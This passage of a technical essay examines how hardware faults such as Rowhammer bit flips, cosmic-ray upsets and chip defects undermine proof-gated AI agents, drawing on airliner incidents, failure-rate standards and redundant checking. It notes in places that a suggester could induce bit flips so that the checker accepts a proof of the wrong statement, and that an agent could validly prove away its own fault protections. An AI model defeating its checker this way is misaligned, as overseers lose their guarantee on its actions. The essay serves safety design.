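This is the clearest measured example of a fault causing a checker to accept what it should have rejected. The signature-checking program worked correctly but used the wrong key. A proof checker could fail in the same way if a bit flip changed its stored target inequality, because the suggester could then send a valid proof of the wrong statement.

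DDR5 has internal error correction and stronger built-in defences than DDR4. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) still flipped bits in all 15 DDR5 modules they tested, and took full control of a standard desktop computer in as little as 109 seconds. According to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*, the modules were all from SK Hynix and dated from 2021 to 2024. So the results don't show how well other manufacturers' modules would resist the attack.

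Each chip's internal error-correcting code failed to stop RowHammer bit flips partly because it repairs stored data only when a program writes to it or during a scan every few hours. Between repairs, more flips can accumulate than the code can correct. The researchers concluded that "on-die ECC does not stop RowHammer" (quoted in The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack*, 2025).

To take control of the desktop, the researchers altered page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. seL4's proof covers the kernel's updates to these tables. But if a bit flip changes an entry, a program can reach memory that the kernel never gave it, even though every line of the kernel's code ran as proved.

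### GPUThor

Graphics cards are important here because an AI suggester may well run on one. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, tested four NVIDIA workstation models with GDDR6 memory. They switched error correction off, tested four banks of memory on each card, and looked for 16-byte words with more than one flip:

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Words with two flips | Words with three flips |
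|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
| A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer on its cards. The code works on 16-byte words. Like the extended Hamming code, it would have corrected nearly all of these errors and detected the 387 double flips, but it could have treated the two triple flips as single ones.

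The team could turn on error correction only for the A6000, because the other cards belonged to a cloud provider. In about four days of testing, they caused 94 errors that the code detected but could not correct, or about one an hour, and one silent corruption. In the silent case, three bits had flipped, and the card flipped a fourth while reporting that it had corrected an error.

The 94 detected errors could also do harm. Lin and colleagues found that programs on the card could keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the system stopped them, long enough for a 1.4-millisecond proof check to finish seven times. A detected error therefore counts as a rejection only if the machine blocks the command to the actuator until it has dealt with the error.

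The same methods produced no flips in the HBM, GDDR6X and newer GDDR6 memory that the team tested. The team suggests that these types may have different defences, but does not claim that they are immune.

### Refreshing and counting

The simplest defence is to refresh all the memory more often, so that fewer activations fit between refreshes. The *Phoenix* researchers told Tom's Hardware that tripling the refresh rate made their attacks unlikely to succeed on the modules in their study. It also slowed a standard set of benchmark programs by 8.4 per cent.

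Most DDR4 and DDR5 memory instead uses target row refresh, which tries to identify the rows that programs open most often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. This method can track only a few rows. In the DDR4 modules that Kamadan and colleagues examined, it could track only one of the many thousands of rows in each bank. Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* calls both this defence and error correction probabilistic, and says that neither is reliable against someone who understands how it works.

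A defence that uses chance can still have a calculable failure probability if an attacker can't predict its choices. Suppose that after every activation, a memory chip has a 1 per cent chance of refreshing the row's neighbours. The probability that 4,800 activations pass without such a refresh is

$$(1-0.01)^{4800}\approx 10^{-21}.$$

A program that opened one row continuously for a year would have less than one chance in 100 million of reaching 4,800 consecutive openings. But if the true threshold were 100, each attempt would succeed with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37 per cent, so the protection would be ineffective even though the calculation was still correct.

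Per-row activation counting removes chance by giving every row its own counter, which goes up by one at each activation. When a counter reaches a limit set below the Rowhammer threshold, the memory signals the processor's memory controller. According to *Loaded Dice* (2026), the controller may keep activating rows for up to 180 nanoseconds, long enough for about three more activations. It must then pause while the memory refreshes the threatened rows.

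A design that relies on these pauses can still contain mistakes. Many rows can approach the limit together, but the memory can refresh only a few of their neighbours in each pause, and a waiting row may receive more activations. Searching all the counters for the highest values would also take too long. *QPRAC* (2025) considers chips with about 128,000 rows per bank, where reading every counter at 52 nanoseconds each would take almost 7 milliseconds. It instead tracks the most heavily used rows in a short priority queue.

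*MOAT* (2024) therefore stresses that the counting standard is a framework whose security depends on how a manufacturer implements it. The paper breaks Panopticon, the earlier design that inspired the standard, and proposes a replacement with a proof of security. *Loaded Dice* reports that *MOAT* and *QPRAC* can protect memory with a threshold below 100 activations, far lower than any in the table above.

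These proofs depend on a premise about physics. *Scalable and Configurable Tracking for Any Rowhammer Threshold* (2023) explicitly assumes, for its own defence, that a bit flips when a row receives more than the threshold number of activations within 64 milliseconds. A proof can show that no row will exceed a given count, but only tests can show which count is safe, and researchers may later find a cell that flips at a lower count. RowPress also weakens the premise because it can flip bits with far fewer activations.

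Counting would still be a great improvement, and Marazzi and colleagues consider it or a similarly principled defence mandatory for future memory. The industry body JEDEC announced the standard in April 2024, but Google wrote after the *Phoenix* work that current DDR5 systems do not support it. Counting also lets a hostile program trigger pauses that slow down every other program using the same memory channel. For a proof-gated agent, the slowdown delays a verdict but doesn't change it.

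### Rates that depend on the software

Logs from the MareNostrum 3 supercomputer suggest a rate of about one uncorrectable error every 65 years in 48 gigabytes of memory, the capacity of an A6000. Lin and colleagues caused about one an hour on that card by hammering its memory. The hammering may not explain the whole difference, a factor of more than half a million, because MareNostrum had a different kind of memory and a stronger error-correcting code. But nobody could have predicted the higher rate from the supercomputer's logs, because its users were not trying to flip bits.

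Deliberate tests don't establish an upper bound on bit flips either. GPUHammer, the first Rowhammer experiment on NVIDIA cards, found 16 flips per gigabyte on an A6000. Later experiments on the same model found 18, 45 and 758, and then *GPUThor* found 114,488, about 7,000 times the first result. Individual cards differ, but most of this increase came from better methods.

Software can also cause faults in some processors by lowering their voltage. *V0LTpwn* (2019) reports repeatable faults of this kind in three Intel models. All of them were flipped bits in the results of calculations or in data moving to or from memory. A proof about skipped instructions, like LAPSE's, does not cover such faults. Only privileged software can change the voltage, so a kernel can prevent the suggester from causing these faults by denying it access to the voltage control.

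Memory is harder to protect this way, since every program has to read it. An engineer could give the checker its own memory chips and let the suggester send proofs only through a narrow connection. The suggester could then not hammer rows next to the checker's data, and failure rates measured in ordinary use would become relevant again. If the two share memory, the owner needs a defence that is proved to limit row activations, and good evidence that the memory's threshold is above that limit.

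## Actuators and control computers: what incidents show

Running the checker on reliable chips with its own memory protects only its verdict. A fault can still alter the command afterwards, or the device may not carry it out. Even the theorems about the light bulb and the garage door cover behavior only up to the output pin.

Actuator failures like these can follow any decision, even one backed by a correct proof. In the earlier example with an honest suggester, a false acceptance happened once in $10^{12}$ decisions. If faults also corrupt one command in a billion, wrong commands reach the valve a thousand times as often as false acceptances occur. Faults can also undermine the fallback action by opening a valve that the agent decided to keep shut.

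Proof-gated agents have no accident record, so this section looks at airliner incidents instead. Computers have had full authority over the control surfaces of some airliners since the 1980s, and accident investigators publish detailed findings.

### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet suddenly pitched nose-down, then did so again less severely about three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, many of them because they hit the ceiling. *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, attributes the event to a combination of bad sensor data and a flaw in the flight-control software.

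The aircraft had three units that measured the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and other flight data. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, so the flight-control computers push the nose down. For most measurements, the computers used the median of the three values, which a single extreme reading can't move far. For the angle of attack, they used the average of units 1 and 2 because of where the sensors sat on the aircraft. If either value deviated from the others, the computers ignored new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

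The flaw was that when the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers accepted the next readings as valid without comparing them. Unit 1 was producing short spikes of wrong data, and one spike arrived exactly as a remembered value expired. It gave an angle of 50.6 degrees, which made the average 26 degrees. The computers then commanded a 10-degree nose-down movement of the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that tilt the nose. A larger error might have done less harm, because an average above 30 degrees would have switched the system to a mode without one of the two protections that caused the dive.

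In a proof-gated agent, this would be a corrupted observation $o$. The elevators moved as commanded and the computers followed their program, but the program was using an incorrect value for the aircraft's angle.

The investigators did not establish that a cosmic ray caused the dive, though popular accounts often say it did. They found that the unit's processor had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another, but could not determine how. They considered a software bug, a hardware fault, temperature, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and found each unlikely to be the trigger. The remaining candidate was a particle strike, for which the ATSB had "insufficient evidence" either way. SIDC's *Single Event Upset*, an article from a Belgian space-weather centre, wrongly reports that the investigators thought a strike extremely unlikely.

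The history of the units suggests that a particle can't be the whole explanation. The same failure had occurred only three times in 128 million operating hours, or about 23 FIT, yet two of the three were in the same unit. If 1,000 equally vulnerable units had been in service, the chance of such a repeat would have been about 0.3 per cent. The investigators concluded that a few units probably had a marginal hardware weakness, which some rare event triggered. An average failure rate would hide this uneven risk, as it does with test escapes.

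A brief trigger started the spikes, which continued until someone switched the unit off and on again. The unit's self-tests were not designed to catch this problem, and it sent out the false angles marked as valid. In the 2006 occurrence, spikes probably continued for half an hour with no reported effect on the flight path, because none of them exposed the gap in the software.

### The A320 recall

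On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. The autopilot stayed on and corrected the dive after four or five seconds. According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, the airline identified one of the aircraft's two elevator aileron computers (ELACs) as the cause and replaced it.

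Four weeks later, Airbus (2025) announced that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". According to its alert to airlines, *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025), the problem affected one type of ELAC running software version L104, while earlier versions on the same hardware were safe. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. Airlines had to return to the previous version, L103+, before the next flight, either by loading the old software or by swapping the computers, which took about three hours of work. Airbus (2025) said around 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and by 1 December fewer than 100 still needed the change.

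The official findings are more tentative than the announcement. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that republishes records of the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists "a concern with ELAC software design as a possible contributing factor" and describes the investigation as still open. EASA, the European regulator, issued its *Airworthiness Directive* (2026) in July to replace its emergency order. The directive also calls a malfunction of the computer a possible contributing factor, and it does not mention radiation.

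The case for a particle strike rests on ruling out other causes, as it did for Qantas. SIDC reports that Airbus, using a simulator connected to real aircraft components, ruled out every other scenario it considered. If a particle was responsible, it probably didn't come from a solar storm, and an ordinary cosmic ray is a better candidate. Ryden and Dyer (2025), in *Expert comment*, found the mention of "intense" solar radiation puzzling because radiation at that altitude was normal that day.

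A real solar storm came on 11 November, when most of the 6,000 aircraft presumably still had L104. In Ryden and Dyer's model, radiation at cruising altitude briefly reached almost ten times the normal level. SIDC cites an estimate of about 60 memory errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak, some 7,500 times the ground-level rate Hales assumed. Yet the European Space Agency's *When the Sun disrupts aviation* quotes an agency coordinator as saying that nobody had reported a major impact on aviation. Existing protections evidently handle many bit flips. If L104 was vulnerable to particles, triggering the fault must also have required a fairly rare hit.

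New software could make old hardware more vulnerable to bit flips. Daniels (2026) explains in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners rely partly on software to catch these flips, since error-correcting memory does not protect everything inside the processor. When he worked on the landing gear of the Airbus A380, his team kept three copies of every critical value, one of them with all its bits inverted, so that the program could detect a damaged copy and restore it. He guesses that L104 added a function without enough protection of this kind. Airbus has not confirmed this.

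A self-modifying agent could make that mistake with a valid proof. Suppose it stores three copies of a value to protect against faults, but its machine model doesn't include faults. A suggester could correctly prove that, in the model, a successor with one copy behaves identically and runs faster, so its expected utility is at least as high. The checker would correctly accept the proof, and the agent would lose its protection. To prevent this, the designers must either include faults in the definition of expected utility or forbid changes to the protective code.

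### An impossible number of votes

In Belgium's federal election of May 2003, a computer in Schaerbeek, Brussels, credited one candidate with 4,096 votes too many. Officials noticed because she had more personal votes than her party's list could have produced under the voting rules. Voters' choices were also stored on magnetic cards, and rereading the cards gave a total 4,096 lower.

Changing the thirteenth binary digit of a total from 0 to 1 adds exactly 4,096, or $2^{12}$. Experts found no software mistake to explain the error and attributed it to a spontaneous bit flip. The size of the error is good evidence for a flipped bit, but it doesn't show whether a particle or a faulty memory cell caused the flip.

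The check worked because the error was large. If the seventh digit had flipped instead, the candidate would have gained 64 votes, the total would probably have been possible, and nobody would have had reason to reread the cards. Errors that pass every plausibility check rarely become widely known, so known cases are a poor guide to how many errors occur.

The Belgian case shows that a single wrong bit can reach an official result, and the Qantas case shows that a system with three sensors and extensive testing can still issue a dangerous command. Neither case alone is enough to estimate how often such failures happen. We have a frequency for Qantas only because someone also counted the hours in which nothing went wrong.

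### Targets for failure rates

Aviation regulators set the permitted frequency of a failure by its consequences. The European guidance that applied to the A330, as ATSB describes it, had these upper limits for the more serious levels:

| Effect | Example | Permitted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Injuries to occupants | $10^{-5}$ |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a small share of occupants | $10^{-7}$ |
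| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ |

The last figure is 1 FIT. The Qantas dive was the only one of its kind in 28 million flight hours, a rate of about $3.6\times10^{-8}$ per flight hour, and the investigators classed it as hazardous. The design therefore met the target for that class, although one event is weak evidence for a rate.

The A320 problem looks worse by this measure, because its worst case was structural failure. At an assumed eight hours a day, 6,000 aircraft fly about 17.5 million hours a year. Even if the whole fleet had flown with L104 for a full year, one event would suggest a rate of roughly $6\times10^{-8}$ per flight hour. The regulators had no basis for assuming that more than 98 per cent of such events would be as mild as the one that occurred, though most might be.

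For industrial equipment, the general standard is IEC 61508, which defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). The targets depend on how often the equipment has to act:

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour, if it acts often or continuously | Chance of failing when needed, if it acts rarely |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ |
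| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ |

The last column covers equipment such as an emergency valve that closes once in several years, and the middle column covers a checker that checks ten proofs a second.

Engineers mostly support these figures by calculation, since testing can hardly confirm the smallest of them. They list the ways each part can fail, take the parts' failure rates from tests and service records, and combine them in a fault tree, a diagram of which combinations lead to the accident. Suppose that the valve opens too far only if a fault corrupts the command, at $10^{-6}$ per hour, while a separate limiter is already broken. If the limiter breaks unnoticed at a rate of $\lambda=2\times10^{-7}$ per hour and a technician tests it every $T=8{,}760$ hours, the probability that it is broken at a random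 moment is about

$$\frac{\lambda T}{2}\approx 8.8\times10^{-4}.$$

The accident rate is then about $8.8\times10^{-10}$ per hour, just inside the strictest aviation target. If the technician comes only every ten years, the rate is ten times higher. The multiplication also assumes that nothing breaks both parts at once.

Design mistakes have no such numerical target. A 1988 US circular said it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" left after development. Regulators instead ask for evidence of how developers wrote and tested the software, and their demands are stricter where a failure would be more serious. IEC 61508 similarly prescribes methods for avoiding design mistakes alongside its numerical targets for random hardware failures. A manufacturer can therefore meet the $10^{-9}$ target on paper even if the design has an undiscovered flaw like the 1.2-second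 gap, because the calculation doesn't include such flaws. A machine-checked proof would be unusually strong evidence about the software.

Aviation also has a fail-safe rule that no single failure, however improbable, may lead to a catastrophe. An agent with one checker on one chip would break this rule if a single false acceptance could be catastrophic.

### Between the verdict and the valve

Engineers can protect a command by encoding it. A single bit flip can turn the approved command of 20, or 00010100, into any of eight other values, from 4 to 148. If the machine sends the number together with its inverse, 11101011, the valve's controller can reject any message in which the two don't match. Engineers can also encode the verdict, using long patterns for "accept" and "reject" that differ in many bits. One flip then cannot turn one into the other, though a processor that takes the wrong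 branch can still send the wrong pattern.

An encoding protects data only against errors that occur after the data is encoded. In the Qantas case, each false angle was a value with the wrong label, and a checksum that the unit added afterwards would not have detected the error. A message should therefore bind the value to the name of the device and a sequence number, so that an old command cannot pass as a new one. Ideally, the proof would be about the exact encoded message, leaving no unprotected step between the checker's approval and the valve's controller.

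With read-back, the controller repeats the command and waits for confirmation before moving the valve. This catches transmission errors but not a jammed motor. To detect a jam, the agent needs a sensor on the valve. The sensor detects the problem only after the valve has malfunctioned, so it helps if the process reacts slowly enough to leave time for a correction.

A range limit works without knowing what the command should have been. If the valve may never open beyond 30 per cent, the limit blocks 52, 84 and 148 but lets the other five wrong values through. A mechanical stop is better than a software limit because a bit flip cannot move it. Limits on the rate of change catch sudden jumps within the permitted range. The ATSB lists range checks and rate limits among the measures that might have prevented the Qantas dive, but adds that every extra feature brings complexity and possible new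 mistakes. The designers knew of no failure that called for these measures. A redesign introduced the gap that allowed the dive, after flight tests had exposed a problem in the first version.

An interlock blocks an action unless some independent condition holds. For example, a pressure switch in the motor's power line could prevent the valve from opening while the pressure downstream is too high, whatever command the computer sends. The switch protects against false acceptances as well as corrupted commands, and it is simple enough for an engineer to test completely.

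Daniels also summarises aviation guidance on limiting how long an error lasts. The software should rewrite its outputs every cycle, so that a flipped output bit lasts only one cycle, and should regularly restore the settings of the processor and its devices. It should also avoid tests for exact equality. A loop that stops only when its counter equals 100 will run past its end if a flip takes the counter from 99 to 227, so the loop should stop at 100 or more.

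Each of these checks needs a fallback for when it fails. For many machines, the fallback is a safe state that needs no computer. For example, a spring can close a valve when power or valid commands stop. A crashed checker is then harmless, provided that the valve is safe when closed.

### No safe state in flight

An aircraft at 37,000 feet can't stop and wait for a valid command, so its fallback has to keep it flying, using sensors, computers and power that can also fail. Designers provide spare computers and simpler control modes, but switching to a spare or back can itself go wrong. The Qantas computers failed when they returned from a remembered value to live data. According to preliminary information in BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigators, the JetBlue dive "likely occurred during an ELAC switchover".

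A proof-gated agent in this position needs a working controller as its fallback, preferably one with its own sensors and its own path to the actuators, because doing nothing is not acceptable. A checker that crashes is also no longer equivalent to one that rejects a proof. The agent's designers would need to verify the handover in both directions, including when a second fault arrives just as the first clears.

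## What repetition, voting and different checkers achieve

The obvious way to avoid depending on a single checker and a single chip is to check every proof more than once. How much this helps depends on how often the checks fail on the same proof.

### Voting with unreliable parts

In his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952, published 1956), von Neumann asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that each fail with some small probability. Without correction, errors accumulate. One of his examples is a loop that stores a single bit by circulating it, with a probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping it in each cycle. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the loop has only a 57 per cent chance of holding the right bit after a million cycles, little better than a random guess.

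His remedy was to run three copies of the machine and take the majority answer. If each copy is wrong with probability $p$, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies are wrong or all three are:

$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3.$$

For $p=0.001$ this is about 3 in a million. Voting helps only if $p$ is below one half.

But something has to count the votes, and it can fail too. If the voter gives the wrong output with probability $\varepsilon$, the probability of a wrong result becomes

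$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2-2p^3).$$

With $p=0.001$ and a voter that errs once in 100,000 votes, the result is wrong about 13 times in a million, and the voter causes ten of those errors. Von Neumann pointed out that a machine with a single output line can't be more reliable than the last part on that line.

Voting after every step limits errors if $\varepsilon$, the probability that a part fails, is low enough. Even in the most favourable arrangement, $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1/6, since otherwise the output becomes no better than a coin toss however often the machine votes. Von Neumann's construction for arbitrary networks needed $\varepsilon$ below 0.73 per cent. He called it impractical because it roughly tripled the number of parts for each extra step in the longest chain, so a chain of ten steps would need about 59,000 parts.

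Von Neumann got around the limit set by the last part by replacing every line with a bundle of lines, a technique he called multiplexing. In a bundle of 100 lines, for example, the machine could treat 80 or more active lines as a yes, 20 or fewer as a no, and anything in between as a malfunction. Groups of three lines feed majority voters, which reduce the share of wrong lines. If 10 per cent of the lines are wrong, about 2.8 per cent are wrong after one round of voting. Each voter's output then splits into three lines to keep the bundle the same size. These three lines always carry the same value, even when it is wrong, so he had to shuffle the lines before the next vote.

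The shuffling was necessary because the formulas assume that errors are independent. Von Neumann also assumed that the parts malfunction independently, though he conceded that it would be a good deal more realistic to let malfunctions depend on each other and on the state of the network.

### Requiring every checker to agree

A majority vote treats both kinds of mistake alike, but a proof-gated agent usually has more to fear from a false acceptance than from a false rejection. It can therefore demand that every checker accept the proof and take the fallback action if any of them objects. Suppose that each checker accepts an invalid proof with probability $10^{-6}$, rejects a valid one with the same probability, and errs independently of the others:

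| Rule | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|
| One checker | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Two out of three | $3\times10^{-12}$ | $3\times10^{-12}$ |
| Both of two | $10^{-12}$ | $2\times10^{-6}$ |
| All of three | $10^{-18}$ | $3\times10^{-6}$ |

When $k$ checkers must all agree, the false-acceptance probability is $a^k$ and the false-rejection probability is about $kr$, where $a$ and $r$ are the corresponding probabilities for a single checker. Requiring two checkers to agree makes false acceptance less likely than taking a majority vote of three.

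If one checker develops a lasting fault and accepts everything, a majority vote accepts an invalid proof whenever at least one of the other two checkers errs. This happens with probability $2\times10^{-6}$, twice the risk with a single sound checker. If all three must agree, both sound checkers have to err, which happens with probability $10^{-12}$.

Requiring two checkers to agree leads to more fallback actions. In the valve example, a false rejection loses 0.02 of expected utility, so two checkers lose about $2\times10^{-8}$ more per decision to false rejections than one does. The agent can recover most of that loss by repeating the whole procedure once after a disagreement, which reduces false rejections to about $5\times10^{-12}$ if the errors don't recur. It should not keep trying until the checkers agree, because if one of them accepts everything, each new attempt gives the other another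 chance to accept wrongly.

Railways and aircraft have used this kind of rule for decades. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, two programs on separate microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system. Both designs had a tolerable fallback. Where the fallback is nearly as dangerous as a false acceptance, a majority vote may be better.

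The component that combines the verdicts is still a last part in von Neumann's sense. If it wrongly reports agreement once in a billion checks, those errors matter far more than the $10^{-12}$ in the table. An engineer can do this step without a processor by putting two switches in series in the valve's power line, each controlled by one checker's machine. The motor then runs only if both switches are closed. A switch can stick closed without anyone noticing, so it needs regular tests. The switches also control only whether the valve moves, not how far, so the valve's controller would have to compare the two commands as well.

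### One chip or two

The formula $a^k$ is right only if the checks fail independently. Suppose that 1 chip in 1,000 is defective, that a defective chip makes a silent error in an hour-long check with probability 0.00082, and that sound chips make none. Both figures come from Google's counts in its data centres. A single check on a randomly chosen chip then goes wrong with probability

$$0.001\times0.00082=8.2\times10^{-7}.$$

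What a second check adds depends on where it runs:

| Arrangement | Probability that every check goes wrong |
|---|---|
| One check | $8.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Two checks on different chips | $6.7\times10^{-13}$ |
| Two checks on one chip, independent errors | $6.7\times10^{-10}$ |
| Two checks on one chip, perfectly consistent error | $8.2\times10^{-7}$ |

When the two checks run on different chips, both go wrong only if both chips are defective and both err, so the agent can square the figure for a single check. On one chip, the 1 in 1,000 chance of a defect counts only once, because a chip that is defective for the first check is also defective for the second. Both checks therefore go wrong 1,000 times as often as on different chips, even if a defective chip's errors are independent of each other. If the chip makes the same mistake every time, the second check adds no protection.

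The table's figures are upper limits for the assumed error rates, because they treat every wrong output as a false acceptance. But 0.00082 reflects the median result in Google's tests, and some defective chips are far worse. Suppose that 1 defective chip in 100 errs in every hour-long check. The probability for a single check then rises to $1.1\times10^{-5}$. A second check on a different chip reduces it to $1.2\times10^{-10}$, but a second check on the same chip reduces it by only about 7 per cent, because the worst chips contribute most of the risk and would err again.

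Against soft errors, repetition works well even on one chip, provided that the machine reloads the program and the proof from a good copy.

Repetition on one chip can also catch some defects, because many of them produce inconsistent errors. Vavelidou and colleagues detected one server's defect only when their tool ran eight instructions before repeating them, which suggests that conditions should differ somewhat between runs. Duplicating and comparing every arithmetic instruction made programs take 2.2 times as long on average.

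If two checks go wrong in different ways, an agent that compares only their final verdicts can miss the errors, because two wrong verdicts are always the same. The agent would do better to have each checker compute a checksum of its intermediate results and to reject the proof if the checksums differ.

### Redundant execution on seL4

Shen, Heiser and Elphinstone (2019), in *Fault Tolerance Through Redundant Execution on COTS* (commercial off-the-shelf) *Multicores*, built a system that works in much this way. It runs two or three copies of nearly all the software, including the seL4 kernel, on separate cores of an ordinary processor, and each copy has its own part of memory. The copies run freely until they reach a synchronisation point, such as a request to the kernel, where the system checks them against each other.

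Comparing all of memory would take too long, so each copy keeps a three-word signature made up of an event count and a checksum of changes to important kernel data, requests to the kernel and output from device drivers. A program can add its own critical data to the checksum, and a proof checker could add each step it verifies. With two copies, a disagreement halts the system, which for a proof-gated agent amounts to a rejection. With three, the system can remove the copy that differs and continue with the other two. If the copies cannot agree on which one is faulty, the system halts.

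Keeping the copies in step is the hard part. If a program's threads share data, interrupting two healthy copies at slightly different points can make them diverge. Shen and colleagues therefore developed a version that can stop every copy at exactly the same instruction. A single-threaded proof checker always does the same thing with the same input, so it could use their simpler and faster version.

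The system still has two limits. First, only the primary copy reads from and writes to devices. The copies can compare the valve command beforehand, but a single core then writes it, and the comparison cannot catch a fault at that moment. Second, the system is designed for soft errors, as Shen states in a doctoral thesis on the work. If manufacturing defects affect all of a processor's cores as often as they did at Alibaba, moving the second check to another core of the same processor would only roughly halve the chance that both checks go wrong.

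The project's developers also changed the kernel, so seL4's existing proof doesn't automatically cover their version. LAPSE's duplicated routines, by contrast, have a machine-checked proof of fault tolerance, though for a much narrower kind of fault. Trustworthy Systems' *Trustworthy COTS Hardware* describes the seL4 project as concluded for now.

### Common causes

Using two chips doesn't make failures fully independent either. In a common-cause failure, one cause makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

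Two checkers on separate machines can share a power supply, a hot cabinet or a processor design. Granville (2023), in *Accepted Proofs*, recounts how the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered the division bug in Intel's Pentium processor in 1994. Nicely was computing a constant from number theory and compared his results with known values. If he had repeated the calculation on another Pentium with the same bug, he would presumably have got the same wrong digits. Two checkers also usually receive the same proof, target inequality and observation $o$, so a bit flip before the machine copies these affects both checkers.

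Engineers often allow for shared causes with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a fraction $\beta$ of each component's failures come from causes that make all the components fail, while the rest are independent. For two checkers that each fail with probability $p$, the probability that both fail is about

$$\beta p+\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2.$$

Safety calculations commonly use values of $\beta$ between 1 and 10 per cent. With $p=8.2\times10^{-7}$ and $\beta=1$ per cent, both checkers fail with probability $8.2\times10^{-9}$, about 12,000 times the figure for independent chips. Nearly all of that comes from the first term, $\beta p$, so using chips with half the failure probability only halves the risk that both checkers fail. In this simple version of the model, a third checker hardly helps.

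The two-checks-on-one-chip example has the same structure. Once the first check has gone wrong, the second goes wrong with probability 0.00082 if errors are independent and with certainty if they are consistent. Sharing a chip is therefore like a $\beta$ between 0.08 and 100 per cent.

The model is crude because it does not identify the shared causes. Its result is also only as accurate as the value used for $\beta$, which nobody appears to have measured for proof checkers.

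### Independently written programs

If both machines run the same checker, a bug in it can cause the same error on both. One answer is N-version programming, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the machine compares the programs' results. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs.

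Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed together.

In the published counts, a version failed on 702 inputs on average, and a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13. Requiring two versions to agree would therefore have cut undetected failures by a factor of at least 54. If failures had been independent, the factor would have been about 1,900. In the beta-factor model, $\beta$ was roughly 2 per cent. Some pairs were much worse than average. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs; if their failures were independent, about two would be expected.

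The shared mistakes came from the problem itself. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. People who write proof checkers may also make the same mistakes as one another, since almost all the known bugs in kernels like HOL Light's involved renaming variables.

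Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of misdescribing it. Their original paper had warned that the result might not extend to other programs, and said that N-version programming could still work but might be less reliable than theory predicted. A later experiment with 20 versions looks somewhat better for the method. *Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that less than 12 per cent of 61 distinct faults were positively correlated, and that only two of the shared faults were difficult, both caused by ambiguities in the specification.

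AI has since made extra versions easier to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents in three programming languages. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115. Many of the failing programs drew a circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them. Using different languages did not prevent shared failures. Of the 146 pairs in different languages where both programs had failures, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

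Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while no group of three failed on more than 419. The threefold average improvement is useful, but far smaller than it would be if the programs failed independently.

Both experiments were about mistakes in programs. Manufacturing defects affect different places on different chips, so two defective chips are less likely to share a weakness than two programmers are. The figure for independent chips may be close to correct for random hardware faults, but independence is not a safe assumption for software bugs or chip design bugs.

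### Checking a proof again elsewhere

Mathematicians have faced the same problem since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Aberdein (2018), in *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*, notes that running their program on many machines would guard against a fault in any one of them. But the program was in machine code, so every machine would run it in nearly the same way and might hit the same bug. He compares this to buying two copies of a newspaper to check its reporting. He finds it more reassuring that referees obtained the same results with different programs, and that later programs were in higher-level languages, which different compilers can translate for different kinds of computer.

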